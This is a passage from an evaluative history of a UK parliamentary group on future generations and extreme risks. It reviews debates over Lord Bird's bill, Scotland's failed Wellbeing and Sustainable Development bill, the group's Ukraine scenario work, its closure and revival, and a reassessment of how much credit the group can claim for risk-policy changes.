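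Larks and Myers were especially worried about infrastructure, because opponents of new building could use vague duties to block it. They wrote that the Welsh Act had led Wales to cancel a road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its cost, and then to halt all road investment. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, had praised the same halt in the Lords as "a practical demonstration" of what such a law could do. Supporters and critics therefore agreed that the Act had affected decisions, but disagreed about whether those decisions were good. Hilton replied that the bill let the government choose its goals, so a government that wanted more infrastructure could use the bill to get it. But he accepted that five separate forms of oversight were too many and might make it harder to get things done.

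The critique also attacked the rules on preventative spending, because the definition was so broad that it could cover almost anything and a department could meet a spending target without preventing any harm. Larks and Myers also feared that extra paperwork would slow emergency purchasing, as existing rules had done when the government needed protective equipment for COVID-19. The law could then leave the future people it was meant to protect more exposed to a catastrophe. Hilton considered this risk very small, because departments could skip an impact assessment if they explained why.

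Larks and Myers objected that the bill's legal clauses never used the term "existential risk". They preferred a narrower reform that Hilton himself had proposed, appointing a chief risk officer.

Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, replied that it was a mistake to judge the bill as an effective altruist project. Bird's office led it, and only three or four of its roughly 100 institutional supporters had any plausible link to the movement. He thought the bill was valuable for representation and oversight. A parliamentary committee, a commissioner, responsible ministers and a longer risk register would nudge politicians to think about future people while leaving the decisions to them.

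Belfield and Hilton also said private members' bills serve mainly as campaigns, since governments of every party oppose nearly all of them. Hilton described the draft as a shopping list, to which Bird's team had added ideas because politicians like to support a bill that contains their own ideas. He said the bill had won the backing of more than 70 MPs and 40 peers, and had received 266 pieces of media coverage. He still thought it would do more good than harm if it passed.

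This answers the fear that a badly drafted bill would become law, but Bird had told the Lords, "I want this Bill to go through". Myers also pointed out that a long list of ideas makes it hard to know which ones people support, and that a bill can make bad ideas popular even if it fails. The counts of supporters and press articles do not settle that question.

Myers and Hilton's deeper disagreement was over how well governments plan. Myers thought British governments often planned badly, and gave the example of policies since the 1930s that had pushed jobs away from the most productive parts of the country. He thought more planning of this kind would make things worse, so he preferred a trial, perhaps with a random selection of mayors. Hilton listed successes in flood defence, cyber security and financial stability, and said he would need strong evidence before leaving short-termism alone.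 The trial Myers proposed was the better response, because neither man's examples could show what a general duty to plan ahead would do.

### The Scottish promise

In Scotland the campaign came closer to getting a government to act. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, proposed a resolution on future generations, and the party's conference backed it in November 2020. The SNP then promised a law in its manifesto for the May 2021 Scottish election, which the group's report misdates to 2020.

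Brian and Hilton claimed the promise as a success for the group. A conference resolution could plausibly lead to a manifesto promise, but the claim that the group made the difference rests on the staff's own account. Hilton also credited Bird's campaign with the Scottish commitment, and the SNP already had a nearby example to copy in Wales.

The Scottish government consulted on a bill in December 2023. The proposals included legal definitions of wellbeing and sustainable development, stronger duties on public bodies and possibly an independent commissioner. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), the consultation drew 180 responses, but ministers decided not to legislate. They preferred to reform the National Performance Framework, Scotland's existing set of national goals, although a parliamentary committee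 had called its use "patchy and mixed".

Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, published a draft proposal for her own bill in December 2022 and introduced the bill on 27 March 2025. It would have required public bodies to give "due regard" to wellbeing and sustainable development, and created a Future Generations Commissioner to issue guidance and carry out investigations. Boyack estimated the commissioner's running costs at between about £676,000 and £1.75 million a year.

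The bill had little to do with extreme risks. Boyack's main concerns were climate targets and short-term thinking in public services. The Scottish branch of the town planners' institute found even the bill's wording on future generations "noticeably weak" compared with the Welsh Act.

The proposed commissioner also faced an argument about how many such posts Scotland needed. In September 2025 the Scottish Parliament agreed not to add new advocacy bodies to those it funded. In December the committee examining Boyack's bill concluded that the post failed the new tests because it was not a last resort and its work would overlap with that of existing bodies. The children's commissioner opposed the post on the grounds of overlap.

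Calvin Jones, a professor familiar with the Welsh system, also told the committee that the Welsh commissioner had 20 or 30 staff and about £4 million a year, against a devolved budget of £30 billion. He was not surprised that big changes had not appeared, though he thought the culture was improving and the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A Scottish office would have faced the same difficulty with only four to 15 staff.

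The Scottish Parliament debated the bill's general principles on 22 January 2026 (Scottish Parliament TV, *Stage 1 Debate*, 2026). Members rejected it by 91 votes to 25, according to the Scottish Parliament, and the bill fell. Pickering, in *SNP vote down Boyack’s Bill*, reported that the SNP had voted against it despite the manifesto promise. Boyack said that the government had "kicked the issue into the long grass" and hoped that the next government would take it up after the May election. As a cheaper alternative, the committee had suggested that the new Parliament give one of its committees an explicit remit for future generations. By December 2026 there was no sign of a new bill or a commissioner.

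## Ukraine, closure, return and the reviews of the group's influence, 2022 to 2026

Natasha Brian resigned in March 2022, and Caroline Baylon agreed to leave her other job and run the Secretariat. She went full-time towards the end of that year. The group still followed its members' interests, according to Hilton's 2025 review, but its subjects shifted towards Baylon's interests in defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Scenario planners describe several possible futures and check how a policy would fare in each.

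### The work with Ukraine's parliament

In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, members of Ukraine's parliament set up an Inter-factional Union called "Strategic Foresight for Ukraine", roughly the equivalent of an APPG. Hilton lists it as the key impact of Baylon's period. According to Giving What We Can, the group contributed to the union's creation by starting a dialogue between British and Ukrainian parliamentarians and running scenario exercises for the Ukrainian parliament.

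The best-documented exercise, "Ukraine 2040", cannot have helped create the union, which already existed and was a partner in it. Over six months, dozens of experts attended workshops on how Ukraine might rebuild. Baylon was a lead author of the resulting report with Ievgen Kylymnyk, who had worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Ukraine. The group's research page dates the report to March 2023, but Hilton dates it to June. The Ukrainian parliament planned to test some of its policies against the exercise's scenarios, but Hilton names no policy that changed as a result. He had not worked on the project and gave the union no scores for influence. The union was still active in December 2025, when it held a joint event with the group.

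Baylon was also well placed to expand the group's work on AI. At the financial services company AXA, she had led research on attacks against AI systems and on the use of AI in cyber attacks, according to the group's *About the Secretariat*. Founders Pledge reported that the group wanted to use extra funding for research and events on large language models, the cybersecurity of AI systems, and lethal autonomous weapons. The plan probably dates from 2023, since Founders Pledge cited the Ukraine scenarios and looked ahead to a general election in 2024.

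That left little time before the Secretariat stopped work. The group's research page lists no AI paper, and Hilton's review mentions no AI project, so the group very likely never did the research. It could have held an event or two that left no record. The group had also hoped to see its inquiry's recommendations included in the 2024 party manifestos, which was impossible because it had not published the inquiry.

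### Closure and return

In early 2024 Baylon flew to the United States to care for her family after an emergency. The group had no steady income to pay for a temporary replacement, so it was left without a Secretariat and lost its registration in March 2024. Hilton understood that Giving What We Can redirected donations meant for the group to its own Risks and Resilience Fund, partly because the group did not exist for a while.

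Baylon began to rebuild the group in mid-2025. It registered again and resumed events in November, with new officers whom Hilton does not name. Hilton had left completely by December. A web search found no events or publications from 2026, but this is weak evidence of inactivity because small parliamentary meetings often go unreported.

### How Hilton scored influence

Hilton's review returned to the policy changes that the Secretariat had claimed in 2020 and 2021 and asked what had come of them. He gave each change three scores:

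- **Impact** is low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advances the organisation's own long-term goals. It does not judge whether those goals are good.
- **Attribution** is the organisation's share of all the useful work that outsiders did to bring the change about. The shares of all organisations add up to 100%.
- **Counterfactual** is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation.

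Counterfactual scores need not add up to 100%. Hilton gave the example of a change that takes ten necessary steps, each done by a different organisation. All ten can claim a counterfactual score of 100%, for a total of 1,000%, although their attribution would be only 10% each if they did equal work. The total can also fall below 100%. If two campaigns were each strong enough to succeed alone, both would score zero, because either one would have brought about the change without the other.

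Attribution also leaves out what ministers and officials did themselves. An organisation that did nearly all the outside work on a reform the government had already decided to make could score close to 100% for attribution but close to zero for counterfactual impact.

| Policy change | Score | 2021 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk assessment | Impact | High | Medium, marked as uncertain |
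| | Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| | Counterfactual | 67% | 67% |
| Scottish plans for a commissioner | Impact | Medium | Low |
| | Attribution | 95% | 45% |
| | Counterfactual | 95% | 95% |

The two risk scores cover slightly different things. In 2021 Brian and Hilton scored only the government's promise to review its approach to risk assessment. In 2025 Hilton gave one score to that promise and the Lords risk committee together, without explaining how he combined them.

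He lowered the group's attribution because other organisations had done much of the later work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for example, had pressed the government to adopt recommendations on risk, and several organisations had kept up the pressure in Scotland. This was a fair correction, but he should probably have lowered the counterfactual scores too. Hilton had feared that the group's gains would fade without its continued work, but found that others had "picked up the slack". If they were willing to do that, some might have pushed for the same improvements without the group. A score of 67% might suit the original promise, but it is harder to defend for the later changes.

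Even for the promise, 67% looks high. Before writing the risk paper, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of the change happening anyway at under 10%. They raised it to about a third because success had come so easily. Earl Howe's earlier remarks about the Integrated Review suggest the chance was higher still.

The 95% figure for Scotland has weaker support. Brian and Hilton argued that other charities were campaigning on sustainable development, not future generations. But they also believed those charities were largely responsible for the title of the promised law, the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill. Charities influential enough to change the title might well have won a similar promise without the group. The manifesto passage that Brian and Hilton quote also contains no mention of a commissioner. They trace that part of the plan to the responsibilities of Patrick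 Harvie, a Green politician who joined the Scottish government after the election.

Hilton wrote in December 2025 that a Scottish commissioner was still possible but "somewhat unlikely". The Scottish Parliament rejected Boyack's bill the next month, so even a low impact score now seems too high.

### What changed in UK risk planning

Hilton judged that the UK had made "incremental, although not transformative" changes to how it identifies and manages extreme risks. He based this on his own reading of public documents, and was looking partly for reforms he had recommended. He added that the government might have made other improvements it had not made public.

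He saw the clearest progress in how officials identify risks. The National Risk Register had become more detailed, which suggested that the internal assessment behind it had also improved. Officials seemed to rely less on reasonable worst-case scenarios, and they now assessed some risks over five years instead of two. The risk paper had recommended both changes. The longer horizon is a modest gain because it only reverses a cut made in 2019.

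The register still left out some very unlikely but very damaging events, such as a supervolcano eruption. It also omitted dangers the UK had not faced recently, such as a "self-coup", in which a sitting leader seizes unlawful power.

Hilton included AI risk among the register's omissions, but he thought the government was acting as if the danger were real. It was funding AI safety research and discussed AI in its National Security Strategy and in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers long-running problems rather than sudden emergencies. He thought officials might have identified some AI risks in unpublished assessments. He did not credit the group with any of this, and the Secretariat's small and mostly unpublished work on AI would have given him little reason to.

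Progress on accountability was slower. The Cabinet Office had appointed a Head of Resilience and a resilience director, but Hilton found that the new role had no statutory powers and no oversight of risk management, which left it well short of the independent Chief Risk Officer he had proposed. In 2023 the previous government promised to open its risk assessment to challenge from academics, industry and other experts, but Hilton found no evidence that it had done so. In July 2025 the current government promised more outside scrutiny and "red-teaming", in which people deliberately look for weaknesses in a plan. It was too early for Hilton to judge the result.

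Hilton also noted a new government resilience framework, some improvements to the local forums that plan for emergencies, and updated official guidance on checking how well departments manage risk. There had been no major effort to prepare households for disasters, and the government had not publicly changed its spending rules to favour long-term resilience. Without money, many plans for unlikely disasters will not be carried out.

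It is difficult to say how much of the progress began with the group. Brian and Hilton report that the government commissioned research on risk assessment from the Royal Academy of Engineering in June 2021. Officials therefore had expert advice from at least one other source, as well as the lessons of the pandemic and the Lords committee's recommendations.

### The price of a policy success

In 2021 Brian and Hilton wrote that the group seemed able to produce "a major policy success for each £35,000 spent". The Secretariat had spent about £101,500 since March 2019 and claimed three successes (the Lords committee and the two promises), or about £34,000 for each.

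But this calculation gives the group full credit for every success. In his 2025 review, Hilton instead counts the committee and the risk promise as one change, with a 67% chance that it depended on the group, and gives a 95% chance for the Scottish promise. That makes 1.62 expected changes, at about £63,000 each. Without the Scottish promise, which was not fulfilled, the cost per expected change rises to about £150,000. Both figures would be higher if the staff had not accepted low pay.

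Even £150,000 could be good value if better risk assessment made a disaster slightly less likely or less deadly. But the original figure is a poor guide to what another £35,000 would have achieved. Brian and Hilton had warned that the group might see "a regression to the mean", with more ordinary results after an unusually good run. Hilton's review lists only one key impact after June 2021, the Ukrainian union, and no new change in UK policy, although Baylon worked full time for more than a year. He gives no costs for that period, but successes almost certainly became more expensive.

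### What outsiders concluded

Founders Pledge recommended the group because of its record and its plans for growth. It cited the Lords committee, the risk paper, the Scottish promise, the campaign for Bird's bill, the inquiry's evidence sessions and a membership of more than 100. All of these also appear in the Secretariat's own accounts. Founders Pledge avoided some causal claims. For example, it wrote that the government had "since committed" to reviewing its methods, without saying that the paper was the reason.

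Founders Pledge appears to have followed the Secretariat closely. It reported that 32 parliamentarians attended the launch of the risk paper, and Brian and Hilton give the same total in one part of their report. But the audience breakdown in their report lists 23 parliamentarians and nine civil servants and parliamentary staff. Founders Pledge very likely copied the mistake. It had no obvious stake in the group's reputation, but almost all the evidence in its published case came from the Secretariat.

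Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities, so it relied on Founders Pledge in recommending the group. But it made a stronger claim about the group's influence. Founders Pledge wrote that the group had supported Rees in calling for the Lords committee, while Giving What We Can wrote that the group had "created" it, which only the House of Lords could do. Giving What We Can later dropped the recommendation when it decided to rely only on evaluators it had investigated itself, so the removal is not evidence that the group's work had become less effective.

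The University of Cambridge had a more direct interest in presenting CSER's influence as large. Its *Existential Risk* (2021) is a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that grades university research and helps determine how much public money each university receives. The case study credits CSER researchers with creating the group, whereas Hilton credits two students. Its main evidence is a statement from the group's coordinator that the group would not exist without CSER's research. This is plausible, since the students' paper proposed the group, but the coordinator was not neutral. Hilton and Baylon were both CSER research affiliates.

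Cambridge also said Lord Bird had confirmed that his campaign would not have started without CSER. That is a surprisingly strong claim, since Bird's own office led the bill and modelled it on a Welsh law. The case study mostly concerns CSER's influence on the group and the bill. Its evidence that the group influenced government is thin and consists mainly of advice to officials at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and mentions in parliamentary debates.

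Brian and Hilton quoted another outside assessment, by an unnamed member of the effective altruism community. The reviewer compared the group with similar organisations and found it "very inexpensive", at roughly $40,000 for one full-time employee in 2020. The reviewer said the group would be at the top of their list if it wanted to expand and had someone to hire. The quoted passage discusses cost but not whether the group had changed any policy.

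The Secretariat also surveyed its contacts outside Parliament. All of them said the group had helped their work, and 64% said it had made them more aware of catastrophic risks. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only eleven people, and the Secretariat chose whom to ask. According to Brian and Hilton, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy quoted Hilton's evidence heavily in its final report, which is a better sign of outside interest. The committee's use of the evidence shows that parliamentarians found the work useful, but not that the government acted on it.

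In their favour, Brian and Hilton claimed little credit for two developments that suited them. They had spoken to UN staff before the UN proposed an envoy for future generations in 2021, but they rated their role as "negligible". When Tracy Brabin stood for mayor of West Yorkshire, she promised to appoint future generations commissioners, and Brian and Hilton called their role in that "small".

### Hilton's lessons

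Looking back, Hilton thought the group might have achieved more with more specific demands, especially about particular risks to future generations. This was a change of mind, since the group's 2020 strategy had favoured a general shift towards long-term thinking. Brian and Hilton had already suggested in 2021 that the group spend less effort on the full bill and look for smaller changes in the same direction.

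They had also advised other campaigners to push on "doors that will open if pushed", but added that there was no benefit in pushing for things that would happen anyway. The risk promise is an example of how hard it is in practice to tell whether a change needs a push or would happen anyway.

Hilton also concluded that once the government makes a commitment, someone has to make sure that officials carry it out. Where many organisations work on an issue, allies can do this, as they did on risk assessment. In Scotland several organisations kept up the pressure and still did not get a law, so follow-up may be necessary but not enough.

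He learned from the closure how fragile a small organisation is. He thought he could have done very little differently, but that a reserve from the group's funders might have paid for temporary cover and kept it registered. He was also unsure whether he should have stayed, perhaps unpaid, when money ran short in 2021. With hindsight, he thought moving on had probably let him do more good, partly because of how UK policy on AI had developed.

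He thought effective altruist donors might for a time have paid for work that did not closely match their interests, because the change from Hilton to Baylon had a large effect on the group's subjects. He wrote that he could have warned the donors more clearly. The Secretariat's stated policy was to set the agenda with the parliamentary members and look for funders who supported it. This protects a parliamentary group from control by its donors, but it also means that a donor who cares about one kind of risk needs to check whether the group still works on it whenever the staff change.

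Hilton also wanted funders to demand better evidence. He complained that policy organisations, including effective altruist ones, often count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact when these only show staff activity. He recommended that these organisations recheck their claims after five and ten years, as he had done, and correct their scores.
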